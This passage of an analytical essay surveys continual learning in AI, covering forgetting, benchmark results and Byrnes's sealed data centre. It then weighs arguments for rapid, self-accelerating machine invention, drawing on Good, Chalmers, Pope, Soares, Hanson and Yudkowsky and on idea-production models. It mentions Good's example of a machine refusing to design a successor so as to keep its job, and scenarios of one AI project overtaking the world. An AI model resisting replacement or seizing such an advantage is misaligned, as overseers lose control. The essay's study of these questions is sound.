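Larger changes have to go into the main weights, which store nearly all of a model's abilities. But new training can destroy old abilities. To see how, suppose a network has only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, which both start at 0. It multiplies its first input by *w*₁ and its second by *w*₂, then adds the results.

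In task A the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. Training raises both weights equally until each is 1. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Only *w*₁ affects that answer, so training raises it from 1 to 3. The network now gets task B right, but it has forgotten task A, where it answers 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Training on the two tasks together would have found those weights, but training on B alone left *w*₂ at 1.

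This is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers first described it in small networks in 1989. In a large model, millions of weights have the role of *w*₁. Developers reduce the forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, but they have to store those examples and pay to train on them again, and the cost grows as the model learns more.

Apart from forgetting, a network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and others trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two new kinds, and so on for thousands of pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not count against it. Its accuracy still fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler network achieves with no hidden units (the processing elements between input and output). One reason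 is that some units end up giving the same output whatever they receive, so further training can hardly change them.

Their cure, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network and periodically resets a few of the least useful units to random starting values, with their outgoing connections at zero so that the reset does not disturb the network's answers. This gives the network a steady supply of fresh units, and in these experiments it kept learning over thousands of tasks. The method does not prevent forgetting and could cause some, because a unit that is useless now may have mattered for an earlier task. The experiments also used networks far smaller than today's language models.

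Other proposals divide the work between parts that change at different speeds. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen model, and the memory updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Another Google design, Nested Learning, has fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that stay stable. HOPE, the model built on it, had at most 1.3 billion weights and did better than ordinary designs of that size on several tests. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

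### Whether experience helps

A system may score well on a task without having learned anything from earlier ones. To measure learning, researchers have to compare the system with a copy that starts afresh on every task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six domains, including programming, disease forecasting and poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works this out early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

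The gain on each question is the score with experience minus the score without. To compare domains, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (*r*ₑ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

where *r*ₑ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ is the average score of the copy that starts afresh, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible average. A system that scores 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a normalised gain of 25 per cent.

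Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 per cent, simply by keeping everything in its context window. With the same method, GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 6.2 per cent. Special memory systems mostly did worse. The most expensive, ACE, gained 8.6 per cent with GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much as using the context window alone.

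Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory. In their paper, Mem0, which extracts and retrieves notes automatically, matched plain context with GPT-5.4, and its gain was slightly higher than plain context's on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. The tasks are also short enough to suit the context window, as Asawa (2026) acknowledges in *Beyond Static Intelligence*.

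He describes two typical failures that a larger memory would not have prevented. One agent decided its sales forecast was too high, lowered it, and then decided the new forecast was too low. It returned to the first figure instead of choosing one in between, as if it had forgotten why it had rejected that figure. Another agent kept notes for a series of medical studies but dismissed relevant ones as belonging to a different study.

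Whether experience can help depends on how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences planned so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later with ordinary sequences, which had no such guarantee. Its measure of gain captures this transfer from earlier tasks to later ones. The planned sequences showed clearly which memory systems helped an agent learn. On ordinary sequences, and on new tasks held back for a final test, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. The best accuracy on held-back programming problems was slightly higher after a planned sequence (71.7 per cent) than after an ordinary one (70.8 per cent).

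*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on longer office assignments, arranged in 120 ladders of five levels each. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the ladders, even with feedback and a second try at each level. A system that could not learn, but had a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached, would pass about 46 per cent of the levels and finish about 24 per cent of the ladders. The results therefore give no sign that Opus 5 improved from one level to the next, although later levels may have been harder, which would hide some learning. Feedback and a second try raised the typical system's score by 5.3 points, but this mostly shows the value of correcting one's work, since the systems were not compared with copies that had no memory.

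*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to invention. Five agents worked through short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from problem to problem, and another started afresh each time.

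Qin and colleagues measured speed by averaging the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. A solution worth 80 points counts as 53 if the agent finds it after ten minutes and 27 if it takes 20. The table gives the advantage of the agents that kept their experience, in points out of 100:

| Agent | Advantage in speed | Advantage in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
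| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 at the end. Most of the advantage came from getting a first working solution sooner, or starting with a better one. The experienced agents were no better at improving that solution afterward.

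In another test, the agents started each problem afresh but received cards with lessons from earlier problems. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, cards from an unrelated series improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did. Some lessons made results worse. One very specific card kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model, much as the NeurIPS agents had stuck to their early conclusions. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. Each series also had at most five problems, and a longer one might show a larger benefit, since the speed advantage on the artificial problems tended to grow as the series went on.

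### Byrnes's sealed data centre

All these tests measure whether a system becomes familiar with a database, an office or a type of problem. Byrnes thinks the term "continual learning" should cover much more. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about the world. He argues that no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the expertise that the same person might gain from 20 years in a field.

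Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Byrnes imagines sealing such a country off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doubts that language models with fixed weights could do the same, however much text they could hold. If a huge textbook of an entirely unfamiliar science were put into a model's context window, he expects that the model could not understand the science well enough to criticise it or build on it.

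Byrnes uses an example from the Atari game Breakout to question whether a model trained to imitate people would also imitate how they learn. A program called a deep Q-network starts by playing at random and adjusts its weights from experience until it plays well. A second network is trained on the whole process, over a million rounds, to predict each move. The experimenter then freezes the second network's weights and lets it play.

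The imitating network may imitate the player at any stage it has seen. But to imitate the player's learning, it would have to work out, with its own weights fixed, what millions of changes to the player's weights would do. Byrnes thinks no practical network can do that, and that the only realistic way to find out what a large learning process arrives at is to run it, changing real weights. The learning then comes from that process rather than from imitation. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person today, or the same person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work in a field nobody has written about.

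The argument is convincing about exact imitation over millions of steps, but weaker as a limit on what a frozen model can achieve. The model doesn't have to reproduce the changes in a human brain to reach a comparable result.

Models learn within their context. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues reported that a network trained on the recorded learning histories of other programs could improve at new tasks of the same kind without any change to its weights. Byrnes hesitates to take that result at face value, though he accepts that learning in context can stand in for a small number of weight changes. The disagreement is about how much learning in context can replace weight changes, and the tasks in Laskin's experiments were very simple compared with a science.

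People also rely on stored knowledge. Mathematicians don't have to rediscover calculus, and a database could in principle hold a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes replies that somebody has to understand the textbooks, which again raises the question of whether a frozen model could. The very simple Python programs from talkie, the pre-1931 model, fit his view, but talkie is a weak model and had only a few examples to learn from, not a textbook. In contrast, some papers in OpenAI's October release build on one another, which suggests that written discoveries can carry over within an established field. Researchers could put Byrnes's claim to a hard test by giving a strong model a good textbook on a subject truly foreign to it.

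The most important reply is that the weights don't have to stay frozen. A system could make discoveries in its context window, select the good ones, and use them to train the next version. AlphaZero did this for chess. Byrnes doesn't deny that such a loop might work, but says the loop would then be doing the learning. His argument therefore doesn't rule out learning in the sealed data centre if it can retrain its models.

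Retraining can cause forgetting, and a discovery isn't added to a model's weights until the next round of training. Checked proofs are safe training data, but a model that trains on its own unchecked ideas about economics or experimental design may become more confident in its mistakes. Machines can therefore accumulate knowledge in their weights most easily in fields where they already do well.

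### Who decides what to learn

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that in current AI, people nearly always decide what goes into the training data, and when. Engineers choose the data, set up the training and repair it when it goes wrong, and after release the model learns almost nothing. The three propose a design in which one system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third, called System M, decides which of the two to use and what to learn from. They base the design on how children and animals learn.

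The diagnosis is sound, and Liu made a similar complaint to Transformer about people feeding models neatly packaged data. The proposed solution is still only a plan, and most of the difficulty lies in System M. To choose what is worth learning, System M would need the judgement about importance that machines lack in other settings. *Continual Learning Exam* sets out a five-step scale for this kind of independence, from agents that learn by fixed rules to agents that choose their own research problems. It places today's products on the lowest step, with signs of the second.

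### The prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei had also said the problem might be easier than it looked. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a major bottleneck that would take more than a few years to remove.

The public evidence from late 2026 favours Patel. In October the best system passed less than half of *Continual Learning Exam*, and in November Qin and colleagues found that experience did not improve the final results of Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither test included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and in late November the newest models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard were Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. All of these tests used models with fixed weights, so they did not measure how well the companies' unpublished methods for changing weights work.

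Douglas's prediction could still come true in a looser sense, since "satisfying" may mean only that users stop noticing the problem. Astra's searchable notes are a step in that direction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the world without continual learning, and the autumn's mathematical results give his argument some support. By OpenAI's account, nearly every one of its October papers came from a single agent answering a single prompt, so those agents did not need to remember problems they had solved before.

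## Why accumulated invention might lead to rapid growth

The argument that inventive machines would expand rapidly is much older than language models. Most later writers start from the version that the statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Turing, Good's colleague in wartime codebreaking, had only asked whether a machine's ideas could set off further ideas without end, but Good predicted that they would.

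### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. His argument then has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
3. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer can design a better one.
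4. The new machine will be a better designer still, so the improvement will repeat.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually.

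Good gave less support for the claim that people will build an ultraintelligent machine. In 1962 B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early book on computers, said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that for twice the money it could probably be ultraintelligent. He didn't explain why doubling the budget would be enough.

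The machines of 2026 surpass people in only some activities. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they stopped working too early on open research questions. However, Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines of its own kind could start the process.

### Whether the improvements add up

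The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the assumption on which the argument most depends, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th generation is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the improvement halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Each machine is more intelligent than the last in both cases, so Good's four steps do not by themselves lead to an explosion.

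Chalmers also notes that intelligence may have an upper limit, and that more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

Chalmers then restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. This version needs only one ability that helps to produce more of itself. His example is programming, since a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. Other abilities grow with it only if they are connected to it, which he finds more plausible for science than for happiness. This matters for current machines because their abilities are so uneven. Agents are already good at speeding up the training of language models, a task with a clear score. If faster training does not also improve their judgement, machines could become much cheaper and faster but still choose poor research questions.

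In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that rapid growth would last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. His examples show that a period of acceleration is weak evidence of an explosion, but not that machine invention would level off early, since population stopped accelerating for reasons specific to population.

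Good's four steps also don't specify how long each new machine takes to design. If each took a century, growth would be slow. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for how the process could be fast. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that machines do the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series finishes in four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. A more practical difficulty is that making faster chips also takes factories and tests, which don't speed up just because the designer thinks faster.

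### The argument from human history

A second argument for rapid growth starts with people:

1. People have changed little biologically over tens of thousands of years, while their knowledge has grown enormously.
2. Their knowledge grew because they could generate ideas, select the good ones and build on those.
3. Machines can acquire all three abilities.
4. Machines would use them faster, because they can think faster and copy what they learn to one another.

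If all four claims are true, machine knowledge should overtake human knowledge and keep growing. Unlike Good's argument, this one does not require machines to redesign themselves. Human brains stayed much the same while science grew, so a machine with a fixed design might also make large advances in knowledge. The argument from history could therefore succeed even if the proportionality thesis is false.

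Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, used human evolution to predict what he called a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly masters many fields at once. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes his observation that people reached the Moon with brains that had evolved for other purposes, without evolution first having to kill off generations of bad rocket engineers. Byrnes similarly thinks that AI with all three abilities could go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge has gone beyond that of ancient Egypt.

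But people with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote, and for most of that time their knowledge grew very slowly, so the three abilities were evidently not enough for rapid growth. Growth became fast when there were many more people, who could write things down and exchange ideas over long distances. Machines would start with libraries, networks and as many copies of themselves as the hardware allows, so they might skip the slow period. The case for rapid growth therefore depends at least as much on these advantages as on the three abilities.

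### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people progressed suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned.

Pope estimates how much faster culture advances than evolution. If a brain makes two small changes a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one change to the species. Even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what a brain learns, about 120,000 changes survive, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast. These numbers are guesses, but far smaller ones would still give an enormous jump. Pope attributes the jump to people finding a way to keep more of what they learned, rather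 than to brains suddenly becoming better at learning.

AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest, so recovering everything they learned would hardly matter. Pope concludes that AI has no hidden reserve like the one culture released for people.

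This was a good account of training in 2023, but it leaves out what happens when people use the models. An agent may spend days discovering how a company's database works or why an experiment fails, then lose it all when the session ends. Across millions of sessions, this resembles the lives of animals before culture, when most of what each animal learned was lost when it died. If companies could collect the lessons and teach them to the next model, they would recover some of this lost learning, which is the kind of waste that Pope says AI doesn't have.

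Nobody has measured how much useful learning is lost this way, but there are reasons to think the loss is far less than a factor of 100,000. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes agents that do ordinary jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model. He expects the first 1,000 consulting agents to learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would learn anything important that was new. One reader replied that tens of thousands of copies could still learn a job faster than a person does, even if they needed 1,000 times as much data, but accepted that this would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars. Research on a new problem may be more like war than consulting. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, agents that kept their experience found a working solution sooner but rarely a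 better one.

### Whether the jump has already happened

Pope's argument implies that language models have already taken the crucial step. People pass on many ideas, other animals very few, and language models can take in nearly everything people have written. Byrnes answers that this explains how ideas spread but not how people select and build on them. A model that can only absorb and produce ideas can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, if people do the selecting and building. Byrnes considers adding selection and accumulation a bigger step, which publicly available models had not taken when he wrote in early 2025.

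The mathematics of 2026 gives some support to Byrnes. Proof checkers do part of the selection, and written proofs allow some accumulation. OpenAI announced one celebrated result in May and published hundreds in October, and some of the October papers used others from the same release. But OpenAI had also moved to a newer model and worked through thousands of problems, so accumulation cannot explain the whole increase. Byrnes's answer also does not show that the missing abilities will arrive suddenly. If machines gradually get better at judging and remembering, progress may speed up gradually too.

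Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate sharply. AI systems might come to contribute more to AI research than people do, or might gather their own data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects each of these to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than everything before it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) questions this in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, because he thinks AI improving AI is very similar to people working out how to teach other people. He asks why research wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude if a machine could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies.

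The two also disagree about whether human history is evidence at all. Pope argues from probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps. If culture alone made the human jump certain, it would have happened with or without such a tendency, so the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. But if the jump had only a one-in-ten chance without the tendency, the estimate should rise to about 71 per cent.

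Mowshowitz replies that if people had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, everyone would now expect less of AI, so the actual history must count for something. He is right, because Pope's explanation is not certain. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* cites Jan Kulveit's point that researchers disagree about which innovation made culture take off. It may have been language, accurate imitation or a new kind of social life. Human history is therefore some evidence for sudden jumps, but how much depends on that unsettled question.

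The same essay tries to reconcile the two sides with "optimization slack", meaning how far a fast learner can go before a slower process corrects it. An animal's brain takes trillions of learning steps in a lifetime, while evolution responds only to whether the animal reproduced, so there is a great deal of slack. Soares thinks AI could have a similar amount, while Pope thinks present training leaves very little. The essay suggests that researchers might measure slack by counting the unsupervised steps a model takes between rewards.

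A reader objected that this would not settle the argument. Pope's side would concede if there were a lot of slack, but the other side would not concede if there were only a little, because developers might still use it. The idea also combines wasted learning with unsupervised learning, and only the waste explains why culture made such a difference to growth. AlphaZero had little of either, since it learned from the result of every game and kept what it learned, yet it went from random play to better than any person within a day. A system can grow very fast without a reserve of wasted learning if it has a reliable way to tell good moves from bad.

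### Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which people all over the economy make, sell and copy. He did not expect any one system to get far ahead, because a system that relied on its own ideas would have to outdo everyone else's combined. He cited Lenat's conclusion that EURISKO had stalled for lack of knowledge, and argued that if intelligence is largely a huge stock of knowledge, anyone working alone is unlikely to produce it.

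Yudkowsky argued that a modest difference in the design of a mind can matter enormously. Chimpanzee brains are built much like ours, but small improvements to chimpanzee life have never added up to science. He also argued that improvements to a mind are harder to trade than most products, because a part made for one AI system may not fit another. An improvement to the system that makes the improvements, unlike a better mousetrap, affects everything that comes after it.

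Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A general learning method achieved what Lenat's project of writing down common sense by hand did not, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But the method needed vast amounts of human writing and expensive hardware, and several companies developed it in parallel, which fits Hanson's account. Patel observes that the leading companies keep overtaking one another, possibly because staff change employers, rumours spread and rivals reverse-engineer products. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP at the same time.

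Patel expects the same to happen with continual learning. Some company will release a partial version, and others will use it, guess how it works and improve on it. He accepts that a sudden, complete solution would decide the contest, but thinks that very unlikely.

This is convincing as long as progress stays at roughly its present speed and companies release what they build. Rivals cannot study a feature that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI had not released the model behind its October papers when it published them. A short lead also matters more when research speeds up. If a company is three months ahead and its AI systems make research ten times faster, it can use those months to do work that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. Rivals might still catch up, but they would have much more to copy.

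Hanson's objection is mainly about whether one system gets ahead, but machine influence could grow quickly even if none does. Many competing systems that trade their improvements might advance faster than one working alone. Hanson himself has speculated that the world economy, which now takes well over a decade to double, could one day double in weeks or months.

### How fast a missing learning method could spread

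Some people accept all this but deny that language models can acquire the three abilities. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that rapid growth could be close even if machines need a new learning method first, because the method might not take long to find and would then spread quickly.

To estimate how long the search might take, Alexander uses a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law: on average, expect a wait as long as the one so far. The last breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind language models, came nine years ago, so he expects the next in about nine years. For a breakthrough as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects to wait 16. He also gives a 25 per cent chance of three years or less for the first and five for the second. A simple formula that matches his figures is

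chance of a breakthrough within *t* years = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

where *a* is the number of years since the last one. With *a* = 9 and *t* = 3, this gives 25 per cent. The formula also leaves a 10 per cent chance that the wait will be longer than 81 years.

The result depends heavily on which breakthrough one chooses for comparison. Alexander's list of landmarks includes models that reason at length before answering, which he dates to 2024, and neural networks, which he dates to the 1950s. The first would give a typical wait of about two years, and the second about 70. People disagree about how big a discovery the missing method would have to be, so the rule can't settle how far away that method is. It does show that needing a new method is a poor reason to be confident that rapid growth is far off.

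The argument about hardware is stronger. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up. Because the data centres now exist, a company that found a better method in 2030 could quickly use it to train a model as large as a human brain. He also thinks the companies already have ideas for new methods and would try them within months if language models stopped improving.

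Alexander's own timeline suggests that hardware was not the only cause of the five-year delay. It lists training on human ratings, which helped turn language models into useful chatbots, as a separate landmark in 2022. A new learning method might also need one or two more discoveries before it worked well, and more hardware would not guarantee them. Alexander also says that companies won't risk pursuing new methods while the current one keeps improving, which could delay the search.

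Patel expects continual learning to improve slowly. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its context window, but researchers were still improving this ability years later. He thinks companies will soon release something they call continual learning, but that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle. Despite this slow start, Patel expects human-like learners within a decade or two, and billions of copies that can merge what they learn.

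A reader of Patel's essay answered that if future models do nearly all the programming and are fairly good at interpreting experiments, five to 15 years of research might take one to three. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create that ability. But designers don't need to have the abilities they design. People built aircraft, for example, without being able to fly. Researchers have also already built tests of continual learning, which would give agents scores to aim at. However, agents tend to drop ambitious ideas too early, and a new learning method could easily fail its first small tests, as neural networks often did for decades.

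## When invention would speed itself up

Economists describe the growth of knowledge with an *idea production function*, an equation that calculates the rate of discovery from research effort and the stock of existing ideas. Charles Jones published a widely used version in 1995. Under such an equation, whether inventive machines would expand rapidly depends on the sizes of a few numbers.

### From ideas to growth

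Let *A* be the stock of knowledge and *R* the amount of research effort. The rate of discovery is then

d*A*/d*t* = *cR*ᵐ*A*ⁿ

where *c* is a constant and the exponents *m* and *n* are elasticities. If *m* is 0.5, one per cent more effort brings 0.5 per cent more discoveries a year, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. Two opposite effects determine *n*. Old ideas provide tools for finding new ones, which raises it, but people tend to find the easy ideas first, which lowers it.

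Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge, *cR*ᵐ*A*ⁿ⁻¹. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate increases with knowledge only if *n* is above 1. If *n* is below 1, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

Now suppose that machines do the research and that more knowledge makes them more effective, so that *R* = *kA*ʰ. Putting this into the first equation, and merging the constants, gives

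d*A*/d*t* = *c*′*A*ᵐʰ⁺ⁿ

Growth therefore sustains itself and accelerates when *mh* + *n* is greater than 1. If *m* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.4, *h* must be above 1.2, so each extra one per cent of knowledge must raise the machines' research effort by more than 1.2 per cent. Good assumed that some condition of this kind holds when he argued for an intelligence explosion.

The shape of the growth depends only on *e* = *mh* + *n* − 1. If *A* starts at 1 and knowledge grows at first by 50 per cent a year, then d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*A*¹⁺ᵉ. The solution is (1 + 0.1*t*)⁵ for *e* = −0.2, exp(0.5*t*) for *e* = 0, and 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)⁵ for *e* = 0.2.

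| *e* | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.6 | 25 | 32 |
| 0 | 12.2 | 90 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 100,000 | infinite |

In all three cases, knowledge first doubles in 1.3 to 1.5 years. After that, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last when *e* is −0.2, and 13 per cent less time when *e* is 0.2. The shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, here ten years, as they do in Yudkowsky's series of ever faster computers.

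Knowledge would not actually become infinite. Nine hours before the end of year ten, the formula implies that knowledge doubles in little more than an hour, while a large training run takes weeks. Long before then, some input that the equation leaves out, such as chips or experiment time, would limit growth, and *e* would fall. The exponents only describe growth over a certain range. A positive *e* also doesn't mean that anything dramatic happens soon. With the same starting growth rate, an *e* of 0.02 would postpone the infinite point to year 100.

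### How much harder ideas become to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated how quickly research gets harder. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found that research had also become harder in other fields, including agriculture. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues conclude from such studies that *n* is well below 1 in traditional industries. Research on software and AI algorithms also suggests that existing knowledge does not speed up discovery enough to sustain acceleration without help from machines.

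When ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of human researchers cannot accelerate progress, but machines doing the research still could if progress increased their productivity enough. Over about 40 years, the density of transistors on chips doubled twenty times, a million-fold increase, while research effort grew 18-fold. Each one per cent of progress therefore required only about 0.2 per cent more effort to keep the pace steady. If machines had done the research, and each one per cent improvement in chips had made them even 0.3 per cent more productive, progress would have accelerated. In a field where ideas get harder to find more quickly, each one per cent of progress would have to improve the machines much more.

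The economist Martin Weitzman had a different reason to expect a limit. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), he treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders get new varieties by crossing existing plants. Suppose people start with 100 ideas, try every new pair in each round, and find that one pair in 50 works. The stock grows to about 200, then 500, then 2,500, then 64,000, which is faster than any exponential. But the number of pairs to try grows just as fast, from about 5,000 in the first round to 3 million in the fourth. If people can try only 5,000 pairs a round, they get just 100 new ideas each time.

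Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn many possible ideas into usable ones. In his model, growth eventually settles at a steady rate that depends on the share of income an economy spends on developing ideas. Machines could raise this limit if they did the developing. In mathematics they partly do, since a proof checker can process thousands of candidate proofs. But Weitzman's result suggests that rapid expansion is less likely in fields where machines generate ideas easily but people still have to spend 100 hours testing each one.

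### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI research takes computing power as well as thought, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If machines supplied a thousand times as much research labour but the number of chips stayed the same, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much research effort would increase if labour grew and computing power stayed fixed, under a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally.

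| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, effort can at most double, however many machine researchers there are. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on leading AI companies. Labour and computing power could easily replace each other in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for the need for experiments to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

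Companies behave as if experiments matter. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of released models, and the rest for other training, mostly experiments. Yet some improvements need little computing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, became much better at programming by rewriting its own tools, without training a model.

A test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that cheap improvements run out quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents made their first gains for less than that, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

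Better algorithms may also be of little use without more chips to run them on. In a 2025 study discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If so, a burst of machine invention might produce methods that pay off only after companies build larger data centres. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept increasing the size of their runs. Machines that had to work with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods.

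### The loops in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in a model of AI research. Here *A* stands for *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train. By one measure, it rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways:

1. Existing methods make further improvements easier or harder to find. This is the effect that *n* measures.
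2. Better methods produce more capable models, and these help researchers find still better methods. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

The strength of the core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If one per cent more efficiency makes models 2 per cent more capable, and one per cent more capability brings 0.1 per cent more discoveries, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. One weak link is therefore enough to weaken the whole loop. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that

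effect of existing methods + strength of the core loop > 1

This is the earlier condition, *mh* + *n* > 1, with *mh* split into steps that researchers can try to measure separately. If existing methods have an effect of 0.5, a core loop of 0.2 would be much too weak to meet this condition.

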